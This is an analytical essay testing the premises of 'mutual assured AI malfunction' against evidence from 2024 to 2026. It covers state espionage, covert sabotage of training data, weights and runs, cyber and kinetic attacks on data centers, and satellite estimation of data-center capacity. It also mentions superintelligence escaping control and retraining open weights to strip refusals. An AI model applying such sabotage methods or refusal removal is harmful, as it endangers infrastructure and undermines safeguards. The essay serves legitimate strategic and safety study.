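# Did events from 2024 to 2026 support the premises of mutual assured AI malfunction?

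## What does mutual assured AI malfunction claim, and how can events test it?

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a theory of deterrence between states that compete in artificial intelligence. It describes a condition in which no great power tries to gain sole dominance through AI, because its leaders expect rivals to discover the attempt and sabotage it before it succeeds. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced the term in March 2025. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which the United States and the Soviet Union each refrained from nuclear attack because the other could destroy it in return.

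Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data. The strategy they proposed combines deterrence with nonproliferation and competitiveness. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI and the chips behind it away from terrorists, and competitiveness includes chip manufacturing and the military use of AI.

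Hendrycks and his co-authors wrote that the great powers were already in a state of mutual assured AI malfunction, whereas most strategic proposals only recommend what governments should do. If they were right, there should be signs of it between 2024 and 2026 in what the United States and China could each learn about the other's AI work, what their hackers could reach, and how their leaders spoke about the other's progress.

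Mutual assured AI malfunction was proposed in response to a rival plan. In 2024 some American strategists had called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI, named after the crash program that built the first atomic bombs. Under that plan, the United States would extend its lead, build superintelligence first and then dictate terms. In *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, a podcast conversation for the publication Lawfare (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks explained the timing of the response. He said that the gap between the two countries had narrowed, so nobody could count on a large American lead, and that AI systems trained to reason were improving quickly. He wanted a strategy to be "lying around" when officials began to look for one.

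### The argument

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks", which include weapons research. If only one state had superintelligence, it might find a way to track submarines or shoot down most incoming missiles, and either ability would weaken its rivals' nuclear deterrents. The argument doesn't depend on any one weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, put more weight on how quickly such a state could develop new ones. The result would be a strategic monopoly, meaning one state's complete dominance over its rivals, gained through AI.

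*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a small lead in AI could grow very large before anyone caught up. American and Chinese developers are only months apart, which would not usually decide the fate of great powers, but the gap could widen quickly in an "intelligence recursion," fully autonomous AI research and development in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. In the Lawfare conversation, Hendrycks gave the rough example that OpenAI might have 200 researchers, and once an AI system can do their work, the company could run 100,000 copies, each at a hundred times human speed. Taken at face value, that is a fifty-thousandfold increase in research labor, though experiments would still need chips and time.

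MAIM depends on the speed of that growth. Delaney observes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, that a very fast recursion would take the rival by surprise, while a very slow one might never produce a decisive lead. MAIM therefore needs the change to take months or years, and Hendrycks and Khoja believe that most projections fall in that range.

According to the argument, a government has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence project whether or not the rival can control the system. A state that keeps control can use the system against its rivals, and a system that escapes control endangers everyone. Assurances of good intent don't help much. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of Russia, which would take little comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful ends.

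Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect governments to act when a rival makes its bid. They argue that spying on an AI project and disrupting it are both relatively easy. A frontier project, which tries to build AI systems at or beyond the best that exist, needs an enormous number of specialized chips. These work together for weeks or months on a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model. The buildings that house the chips use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat. Satellites can spot these buildings, and missiles can hit them. A government could try to put them underground, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect that this would add years and great expense, and that rivals could sabotage the site during construction.

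The last step is deterrence. A government that understands all this will expect rivals to wreck its bid for dominance before completion, so it will not make the bid, or will make it only on terms that its rivals accept. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the rivals' response preventive sabotage, which means disabling an AI project before it yields a decisive advantage, without waiting for an attack.

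Stated this way, the argument makes a technical claim, that hackers can get into a data center. It also claims that a government would order them to break what they find there, and that the other government holds back for fear of it. These last two claims are about what the leaders of two secretive states believe. Evidence for the technical claim is much easier to find, and it is easy to mistake for evidence of the other two.

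### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues rank the means of sabotage on an escalation ladder, from the quietest to the most violent. Strategists used the same image for the stages by which a Cold War crisis might grow into nuclear war.

1. Espionage. Intelligence agencies collect details of the rival's project, to judge how far along it is and where it is weak. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that a single undisclosed flaw in Slack, the messaging service, would let China read most of what goes on inside the leading American companies.
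2. Covert sabotage. Planted or blackmailed insiders tamper with the training data, with the chip factories, or with a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Hackers might also degrade a training run just enough for the finished model to disappoint. The precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment program while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong.
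3. Overt cyberattack. Here the attacker gives up on concealment and goes for the cooling systems of a data center or for a nearby power plant. The victim knows at once that something has happened.
4. Kinetic attack, which means physical attack with drones, missiles, bombs or explosives. The authors think that some leaders would consider it if all else failed, but that they probably wouldn't need it.
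5. Broader hostilities. The attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI, or moves the dispute onto the existing ladders of military confrontation.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, David Abecassis describes two uses for an escalation ladder. It gives the other side chances to back down, and it suits an attacker who has to try the milder measures to find out whether they will work. Abecassis questions how well they would work. He notes that even Stuxnet probably reached only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it might have hit, and that a developer whose training run goes wrong can resume from an earlier saved version.

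Activity at the bottom of the ladder is weak evidence for the theory, because states spied on one another's technology long before anyone worried about superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja, defending the theory, write that intelligence agencies "do not need much excuse" to spy on AI developers, and that military hackers need little excuse to prepare attacks on data centers. That is a good reason to expect such activity, but a government that wanted only trade secrets and had never heard of a strategic monopoly would carry out the same break-in. Confirmed acts would reveal more about motive the higher they were on the ladder.

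### Description and advice

Delaney distinguishes two claims that are both called MAIM. "Descriptive MAIM" is the claim that threats of sabotage will hold states back. "Normative MAIM" is the claim that a balance based on such threats is the safest available path and that people should try to bring it about. He thinks many responses to the 2025 paper confused the two.

Hendrycks and colleagues make the descriptive claim more strongly in some places than in others. They write in the abstract that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" of the AI superpowers, in the executive summary that the world is "already approaching" such a condition, and in an appendix of answers to likely questions that MAIM "may soon exist". Two weeks after publication, Hendrycks was more cautious still, telling Frazier, "I'm describing where the world might be at later." He added that he was not claiming that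 China currently talked in these terms. He expected officials to come round as AI became more prominent.

By September the meaning of the term had shifted a little further. Hendrycks and Khoja describe the existing condition as an impulse toward sabotage, a regime of "unstructured preemption", and use MAIM to name the stable deterrence framework that the right measures could turn it into. The March paper had applied the name to the existing condition, which on this version is only the starting point.

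The strong version of the claim, that MAIM was already in force in early 2025, implies that both governments already found a rival's bid intolerable and already felt the risk of sabotage. The record can help test that. The claim that MAIM will arrive once leaders grasp what AI can do is a forecast, and two or three quiet years are only slight evidence against it. The strong version is the one in the abstract and the one that drew attention, so it is the natural one to test against events. Evidence against it, however, would not refute the forecast.

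To keep the balance stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make the escalation ladder clear to one another and the strategic situation "common knowledge", meaning that each side knows it and knows that the other does too. They recommend inspections, and better cyber weapons so that no government has to use missiles. They also recommend building data centers far from cities, so that an attack on a power plant that feeds only a data center would not cut power to hospitals. Hendrycks compares this with the nuclear doctrine of city avoidance, under which the superpowers targeted military bases before populations. He does not think American AI companies should try to make themselves impenetrable to foreign intelligence services, because he believes the attempt would take years, hurt their competitiveness, and leave rivals nervous about work they could not see. Hendrycks and colleagues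 say they are not advocating attacks.

Others have proposed different responses to the same danger. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organization RAND, Mazarr prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also look to resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Events can't settle which advice is best. The advice might be sound even though no balance of sabotage existed in 2025, and a real balance might be terrible to preserve. But if a government followed the advice by moving its data centers or opening them to inspectors because it feared sabotage, that would show that it saw the situation as Hendrycks and colleagues do.

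### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Under MAD, each side could absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker, an ability strategists call a secure second strike. The forbidden act was a discrete event, a launch. Retaliation would come afterwards, and the victim had to know whom to hit. This is usually called deterrence by punishment, because retaliation would leave the attacker worse off even if the attack went to plan.

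Hendrycks and Khoja wrote in September 2025 that MAIM relies on preemption and depends on neither retaliation nor attribution. A state sabotages a rival's project when it perceives an imminent threat, and the prospect of losing the project deters the rival. A state that expects its training run to fail has reason to hesitate whether or not it could ever prove who had interfered. This is closer to deterrence by denial, which discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear program. They also set a more modest standard of success. MAD has helped to prevent nuclear war for generations, while MAIM needs only to hold off destabilizing projects for some years, until governments can reach a verifiable agreement.

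Hendrycks and Khoja were replying to, among others, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, in which Peter Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation and clear attribution on which MAD rests. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that this objection fails if MAIM works by preemption. But *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that introduced MAIM, invited the objection by likening MAIM to MAD in its abstract and referring to a "retaliatory response" in its conclusion. The top rung of its escalation ladder, which includes threats to assets outside AI, is also punishment rather than preemption.

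Sabotage can still deter when the victim doesn't know who did it, but the victim must at least suspect sabotage or have heard beforehand that such attacks happen. If hackers subtly spoil a training run, its engineers may mistake the damage for an ordinary failure, and the attack then delays the project without making its owners more cautious.

Another advantage of nuclear deterrence was that both sides had seen proof of the threat. Atomic bombs had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and each superpower could detect the other's continuing weapons tests. No comparable demonstration exists for the sabotage of a frontier AI project. Critics also question whether the threat of delay alone would deter a state that believed its survival was at stake.

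### Five premises

Abecassis derives seven conditions for MAIM to hold from the general theory of deterrence. Three concern the red line, the stated or understood point at which a state would act against a rival's project. It must be impossible to commit the unwanted act without crossing the line, and the deterring state must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. The rival must also believe that the deterring state can and will carry out its threat. Finally, the threatened cost must exceed the expected gain, and the rival government must respond to costs and benefits. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the same institute, say that MAIM's stability depends on how well states can see each other's projects, how well they can sabotage them, and how long a state would need to break out, or advance secretly beyond the permitted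 level.

Delaney's version is a chain of three conditional forecasts, with the United States in the lead and China as the potential saboteur. He sees about a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he sees about a 60 percent chance that it will take action that delays American AI by at least six months. If it does, he sees about a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is roughly 25 percent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6). These figures are one analyst's judgment, but the structure is useful because it shows that a conclusion can be improbable even when each step toward it is more likely than not.

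Delaney's steps are mostly about the future, but testing the argument against recent events requires premises about the present. The strong version of the argument yields five such premises.

| Premise | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility: rivals can see each other's frontier projects | Thefts of designs or internal plans; official estimates of the rival's progress that turn out accurate; satellite tracking of large data centers | An advance that takes the rival's government by surprise; a large project that stays hidden; estimates that prove badly wrong |
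| Cyber sabotage: rivals can penetrate and disrupt those projects by cyber means | Break-ins at frontier developers that reach the systems used for training; hidden access to the power or cooling that a data center depends on | Intruders who get no further than office email; developers who catch intrusions early or recover a damaged training run within days |
| Physical exposure: owners cannot protect data centers from physical attack | Drones, missiles or saboteurs that put a large data center out of action for a long time | Defenses that stop such attacks; operators who quickly move the lost work elsewhere; large facilities that survive underground |
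| Intolerance: governments regard a rival's bid for AI dominance as intolerable | Official statements, doctrine or orders under which the rival must not succeed, whatever one's own progress | Officials who treat AI as an economic race; a government that sells its rival the means to catch up |
| Restraint: both governments know all this and hold back because of it | Leaders or documents that give the risk of sabotage as a reason to slow, relocate or open up a project | An undisguised bid for dominance by a government that takes no account of sabotage; official strategies that never consider it |

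In the evidence on cyber sabotage, a state-linked intrusion is a break-in to computer systems that a government or credible investigator attributes to another state or its contractors. Pre-positioning means gaining hidden access to a system in peacetime so that it can be disrupted later. Pre-positioning is stronger evidence of planned sabotage than an intrusion alone, because someone who only wants to steal information has no use for a power station's controls. But hackers with hidden access to an electricity grid may be preparing for a war over Taiwan rather than for an attack on the data centers it supplies.

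The premises are not equally important. Cyber sabotage and physical vulnerability can partly substitute for each other. If hackers could reliably stop a training run, a data center's air defenses would hardly matter, and *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that kinetic attacks will be unnecessary. If cyberattacks only delayed a developer by a few days, the theory would depend heavily on missiles, and so on a government's willingness to start something close to a war. Visibility has no substitute, because a government that cannot tell an ordinary project from a bid for dominance will strike too early or too late.

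Restraint is the hardest premise to establish because it concerns why something did not happen. From outside, two countries that have never considered sabotaging each other's AI look the same as two that often consider it and are afraid. The restraint must also be mutual, which is even harder to establish. If the United States could disable Chinese projects at will and China could do nothing in return, the United States would have superiority, but the restraint would not be mutual.

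### Grading what officials say

The premise of intolerance depends largely on official language, which is full of talk of races, threats and the need to win when the subject is AI. A four-step scale helps to sort these statements. The examples here are invented.

| Step | What the official conveys | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | The rival's AI program is something to outpace | "We must lead the world in AI." |
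| Threat | The program endangers the country's security | "Their AI will make their missiles harder to stop." |
| Intolerable threat | The government will not live with the rival's success | "We cannot accept a world in which they alone have superintelligence." |
| Threat that warrants sabotage | Disabling the rival's projects would be a justified response | "If they begin that training run, we will end it." |

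MAIM requires both governments to see the other's AI progress as at least an intolerable threat. A statement counts as evidence that a government was ready to act only if it treats that progress as warranting sabotage. Otherwise, the evidence has to come from the government's conduct. Much strong language falls short. For example, a president can keep a vow to win the AI race by speeding up his own country's AI development. Export controls on chips are more ambiguous. They show that a government sees the rival's progress as a threat, perhaps an intolerable one, but they are a public and lawful way to slow it down. In April 2025, Abecassis asked why the world did not already see threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress "beyond export controls".

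How much a statement shows depends on who makes it and what it is about. Heads of government, ministers, military commanders and formal strategy documents can commit a state. Statements by legislators or professors at military academies may show which ideas are in circulation, but they can't commit the state. Alarm about a specific weapon, such as a rival's AI-guided drones, is weak evidence of concern about superintelligence.

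Officials' statements are also an unreliable guide to their beliefs, because officials exaggerate to win budgets and keep quiet about plans they intend to carry out. Silence about sabotage is still some evidence that a government isn't prepared to do it, more than silence would be for most secret policies. A willingness to sabotage deters rivals only if they know or guess that it exists, so a government that wanted its rivals to fear sabotage would have a motive to tell them, at least in private.

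### Four verdicts

Each premise gets one of four verdicts. It is supported if public evidence from named governments or credible investigators shows that it holds for both countries, and for frontier projects specifically. It is partly supported if the evidence covers only one country, concerns a related target such as telephone networks rather than AI developers, or establishes a weaker version of the claim. It is not supported if the evidence points against it, or if events should have produced evidence for it but did not. It is untested if no such events occurred.

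Distinguishing "not supported" from "untested" requires particular care when judging restraint. If neither country made a bid for dominance that the other recognized as one, there was nothing to sabotage or hold back from, so the absence of sabotage is little evidence either way. It would count against the theory if one country openly announced such a bid and the other watched it proceed without acting or making threats.

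Secrecy limits all these verdicts. Barnett and Scher list the precedents for international sabotage of military and private projects as an open question, and note that much of the information is probably classified. They cite American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program, Allied sabotage of Germany's during the Second World War, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. Stuxnet, the worm used against Iran, came to light only because it spread to computers outside its target and private security researchers analyzed it. Neither the American nor the Israeli government has officially acknowledged it.

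The gaps in the public record are also uneven. American prosecutors and security companies regularly publish their findings on Chinese hackers, while American operations against China mostly become public through leaks or through accusations by Beijing that outsiders can seldom check. If the record shows Chinese intrusions and few American ones, the reason may be that American sources publish more. The absence of a reported event therefore counts against a premise only if the event would probably have become public. A missile strike on a data center would be known within a day, but a sabotaged training run might never be revealed.

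## How well could each side see the other's frontier projects?

To sabotage a rival's bid for dominance in time, a government has to know where the rival's computing power is, how capable its AI systems are, and whether any project is close to a decisive advance. From 2024 to 2026, outsiders could learn a good deal about data centers and a fair amount about released models. They could learn much less about what developers were doing with unreleased models, which is probably where a bid for dominance would start.

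### Where the computing power is

A large AI data center is hard to hide because it produces so much heat that its cooling equipment extends onto the roof or the surrounding land. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from Epoch AI, a research organization that follows trends in AI, explains that the chillers are too big to conceal. Epoch AI used this fact to build a public atlas of data centers, which began with 13 American sites.

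Epoch AI's *Methodology* names three outward features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or a factory: cooling units topped with fans, a row of backup diesel generators, and an electrical substation close by. Analysts hear of a site through company announcements, news reports or planning records. They find it on satellite images, then count the cooling units and the fans on each one. A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts the type, number and size of the units into the amount of heat they can remove. The calculation is then simple:

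IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.

At a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch's analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, an implausible amount for a building of that size. When they know the number and type of chips at a site, they can estimate from the chips' power needs instead, which is more reliable. They also compare estimates from different sources. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates ranged from 139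 to 190 megawatts of total power per building, and Epoch settled on 147. It expects about 80 percent of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, the Memphis data center of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts. By early November, Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked an Amazon-owned site in New Carlisle, Indiana, above it, at about 1,037 megawatts. Epoch also lists that site under Anthropic's name. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. With an error factor of 1.4, Colossus 2 could have anywhere from about 680 to 1,320 megawatts, so the order of the top two is uncertain, and another edition of Epoch's list puts Colossus 2 first. The order would hardly matter to a saboteur, who needs to know only where the sites are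 and roughly how big they are.

Power is only a rough guide to a site's computing capacity, which analysts express in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's performance. New Carlisle has the most power but comes third in computing capacity on Epoch AI's list, with about 818,000 H100-equivalents, behind Colossus 2 (1.1 million) and Abilene (1.0 million). The difference comes from the chips, which a satellite can't see. When nobody has disclosed the chip type, Epoch infers it from what the owner was buying at the time.

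The same method works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia from the clearing of the land in October 2023. The analysts judged that the first building was running in June 2025 because its structure was complete and some of the fans left colored streaks on the satellite image, a sign that the blades were turning. At another building, they noted the cars parked outside. They also had a local government notice that a further building had completed its acceptance filing. By August 2026, they estimated the site at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI revises these estimates as evidence comes in, and its *AI data centers updates* gives the earlier figures as 184 megawatts and 89,000 H100-equivalents.

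Horinger has about 18 percent of Colossus 2's power but, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, only 7 percent of its computing capacity, because Huawei's chips do less computing per megawatt. An observer who counted the cooling towers and assumed the site used the best American chips would overestimate its capacity by a factor of about two and a half. Analysts would underestimate a building's capacity by a similar factor if they believed it held Huawei chips but it was filled with smuggled Nvidia ones.

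### What the atlas misses in China

Public coverage of AI data centers has grown quickly. In November 2025, Epoch's atlas covered about 15 percent of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. A year later, Epoch put the share at 45 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. Most of the sites are American. *The Build-out*, Globaia's visualization of Epoch's data, shows only three Chinese sites among 86 and attributes this to what open sources can verify. Epoch already applies a lower size threshold abroad to make the coverage more balanced.

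China's real share is certainly larger than three sites in 86 would suggest. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, customs records indicate that since 2022 about 10 percent of the world's AI computing capacity has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72 percent in the United States. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, adds up four sources of supply to count all the computing capacity that Chinese developers can use, wherever it is.

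| Source of computing capacity | Central estimate, in H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

ChinaTalk separately worked backward from what Chinese models need and also arrived at about 2.8 million, though it is confident only that its figure is right to within an order of magnitude. The first three rows, which cover chips inside China, add up to about 1.8 million. The sites at Horinger and Ulanqab, the two in Inner Mongolia for which Epoch has published detailed estimates, together hold about 204,000, roughly a ninth of that total. Much of the rest may be in buildings below the size that Epoch tracks, or in large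 ones it has not yet found or measured.

Smuggled chips are the hardest part of the Chinese total to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, about 50% higher than ChinaTalk's figure, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. Trade statistics also suggest a large flow. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. News of one alleged scheme to sell China $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

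Renting chips abroad also makes a project harder to see. Carnegie Endowment (2026) found solid evidence that Chinese companies lease computing power in third countries, and concluded that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Carnegie's account is more convincing than that of ChinaTalk, which doubts that such chips are much use for large training runs because of the delay in communicating with them from China. The connections that matter most in training are those among the chips, which sit together, and engineers can send instructions from anywhere. If Carnegie is right, an American analyst who counted cooling towers only in China would have missed the main sites where two of China's leading developers trained their most advanced models.

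Some of the missing information may be in the United States. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their capacity served companies based in China, and none would answer. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required cloud companies to identify their customers, and more than two years later ChinaTalk was still calling for one. It hoped the government had its own secret estimate. American agencies have human sources and better satellites than Epoch can hire, so they knew at least as much as the public atlas shows, though satellites could not show who was renting the chips.

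### What Beijing could see in America

Beijing could learn the location and size of American data centers largely from public sources. American developers apply for air quality, water and building permits, and many local governments put the applications online, sometimes with blueprints and the number of buildings planned. Epoch has also drawn on a tax abatement agreement, notices from a grid operator and Musk's posts about Colossus. Its atlas is public, so the Chinese government can read it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a firm called SemiAnalysis sells its own model of data centers to companies.

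These sources also reveal sites before they start operating. The biggest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a foreign government would normally have many months to notice one. Epoch already lists the largest American sites due in 2027 and 2028, with their projected power. China's permits are less useful to outsiders, and Epoch says it can't project a site's development as far ahead without such documents.

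Even in America, knowing who owns a data center may not reveal which AI developer uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their capacity from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and often keep secret who uses which site. The same problem arises at Ulanqab, where Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates the site's power at 221 megawatts but says only that the chips are "possibly" ByteDance's.

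A developer can also spread one training run over several places. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained the largest version of its Gemini model on chips in several data centers. An observer who looked for a single giant building would underestimate the size of such a project. Epoch counts buildings less than about 10 kilometers apart as one data center, but it does not claim to know whether those buildings are networked together or whether sites in different states are working together.

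### What the models could do: the surprise of DeepSeek-R1

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer little known outside the field, released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. DeepSeek reported that R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, which had first been shown the previous September. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day because investors feared that AI might need fewer chips than they had assumed.

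The United States had restricted sales of its best AI chips to China in October 2022, and many people in Washington expected the controls to keep Chinese developers well behind. Another common assumption was that building a frontier model required a very large budget. R1 appeared to refute both. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, wrote that senior policymakers from the Biden and Trump administrations "professed to have been surprised", as were many leading American developers. It inferred that the intelligence agencies had given little warning.

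DeepSeek disclosed some of its progress before it released R1 in January 2025. It showed a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024, and in late December it published a technical report on V3, the general model on which it built R1. According to the report, V3's final training run took less than two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and would have cost about $5.6 million at rental prices. DeepSeek noted in the report that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people left that out when they repeated the figure in January.

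The chips were also public knowledge. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 controls, and Chinese customers bought roughly 116,000 of them, by ChinaTalk's count, before Washington extended the controls to cover the chip in October 2023. DeepSeek's run used fewer than 2 percent of that number. A cluster of that size draws about three megawatts, too little to appear in Epoch's atlas, which starts at around 100 megawatts.

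A technically literate reader of DeepSeek's publications could have given warning of R1, though satellites could not. The surprise came more from American inattention than from Chinese secrecy. This is only partly reassuring for the theory, because officials who can overlook a report that a developer posted online may also fail to recognize a stolen document that describes something far more dangerous. We also do not know whether the intelligence agencies missed R1. Policymakers may not have read what the agencies sent them, or may have found it convenient to say that nobody had warned them.

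DeepSeek's R1 shows that a rival could misjudge the gap between American and Chinese AI by many months, although R1 was not a bid for dominance and did not put China ahead.

### What official assessments and open weights add

In their annual public threat assessment of March 2025, the US intelligence agencies judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. This judgment concerns China's ambition, and a president could not use it to determine how far along any Chinese developer was.

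The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. The best American model it tested outperformed the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and the gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity. These comparisons call for some caution because the Commerce Department also promotes American AI. But DeepSeek releases its models' weights, so independent researchers can download the same models and check the results.

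Open weights give a foreign intelligence service unusual access to a model. Analysts can run it on their own computers indefinitely without the developer's knowledge. They can see its size and design, and can retrain it to remove its refusals and find out what it would do for a military user. They can't learn from the weights what data the developer used, how many failed experiments came before, how many chips it owns or what it is training now. The developer also chooses which models to release and when, so tests of downloaded weights may not show what its best current model can do.

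The leading American models are less open to Chinese analysts, because their developers don't release the weights. The analysts can still buy or borrow access and put questions to the models. Distillation (training one model on another's answers), the subject of a US advisory in September 2026, requires the same access. American companies also publish benchmark scores and long safety reports for new models, and outside organizations test them. China's intelligence assessments of these models are not public, but an analyst in Beijing with a subscription and good English would have known roughly how capable the released American models were.

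By late 2025, both governments could therefore measure each other's released models fairly well, but MAIM depends on their knowing about unreleased ones.

### How close a project is to a decisive advance

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the red line at an intelligence recursion, or fully automated AI research. If a company began one in a data center it already uses, the building, chips and cooling units would not change. Epoch's figures are for the power a site can draw, and actual consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of that. Better instruments might show that a site had become busier, but not whether it was training a model, answering customers or running automated researchers.

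It can be hard to tell from a satellite image what a data center is for. TechNode (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, described a data center that DeepSeek is building in Inner Mongolia. It would start with at least 160,000 of Huawei's newest chips and eventually use power on the scale of a gigawatt. Only one operating site in Epoch's November ranking was that large. On a satellite image, the finished complex might look like China's boldest bid for dominance. But according to Bloomberg's sources, DeepSeek means to use the chips for inference, which is running finished models to answer users, and has no plans to train models on them.

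Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to spare data centers that only run consumer services, so the purpose of such a complex would matter a great deal. But even a reliable report that a site does only inference would not show that it runs only consumer services, because an intelligence recursion would consist largely of running many copies of a finished AI researcher model, which is also inference. DeepSeek could also later use the chips for something else. To distinguish a consumer service from a recursion, a foreign government would need to see the instructions that the systems receive, or hear from someone who had.

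People and documents are therefore the main sources on this subject. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, from Tech Buzz China, analyzed a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described in unusual detail the company's computing infrastructure and how it trains and deploys its models. It also examined whether another Chinese company, Meituan, could plausibly have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators, as it claimed. Outsiders were still working out whether to believe Meituan, even though its claim was public and concerned a very large cluster.

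American companies disclose more than Chinese ones, including some figures on how much of their own research AI systems now do. But they decide what to measure and when to publish, and a company that had made a decisive advance would have good reason to keep quiet. A spy inside the company, or a hacker in its messaging system, could find out what it withheld. China probably had the easier task in spying, because American laboratories were poorly secured and their staff talked freely, while Chinese companies worked under a government that watches its citizens closely.

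Nobody is known to have made a decisive advance between 2024 and 2026, so there is no public case of either government learning of a rival's in time, or too late. The record of known surprises is also biased, because it would omit any project that stayed hidden.

### Arnold's four problems

In August 2025 the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that difficulties like these could make the whole scheme fail. The essay appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Arnold worried about two kinds of mistake. A state might see a danger where none exists, sabotage a harmless project and start a conflict. He imagined American officials treating a Chinese stockpile of chips as evidence of a rush to build superintelligence when the chips are meant for a national cloud service. A state might also miss a real danger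 and find out only after its rival has become dominant. He traced both mistakes to four problems.

He began with the choice of what to watch. Chips, computing power and data centers are the obvious things to count, but better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data could matter as much, and none of these is visible from above. His example, R1, is a good one, though the rest of the DeepSeek story weakens it somewhat. DeepSeek, famous for its efficiency, went on to plan a gigawatt-scale data center, which suggests that clever methods make chips more useful without making them unnecessary. Counting chips gives a rough upper limit on what a country can attempt, but below that limit, as R1 showed, the count can be badly misleading.

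Arnold also worried that a laboratory might achieve a breakthrough and use it before its rivals understood what had happened. Because both governments know this, each might be tempted to strike early on weak evidence. The events of 2024 to 2026 hardly test this concern. DeepSeek gave the world two months' notice, which was enough for anyone paying attention. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years, and conclude that rivals would have plenty of time to disrupt it. Their conclusion holds only if someone notices the recursion when it starts, which is when there is the least evidence of it.

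He also expected AI development to become too dispersed to follow, with at least a dozen American laboratories working at the frontier, several more in Europe, and some of them spread over many sites. The evidence suggests that American hardware is instead concentrated in a few companies. Epoch estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. A foreign intelligence service that watched those five and SpaceXAI would cover most of the American hardware. China's computing power is much more dispersed, and over a third of it may be in data centers abroad that belong to others. This makes Washington's job harder, and Arnold thought Washington already had the harder job because Chinese laboratories are more difficult to infiltrate.

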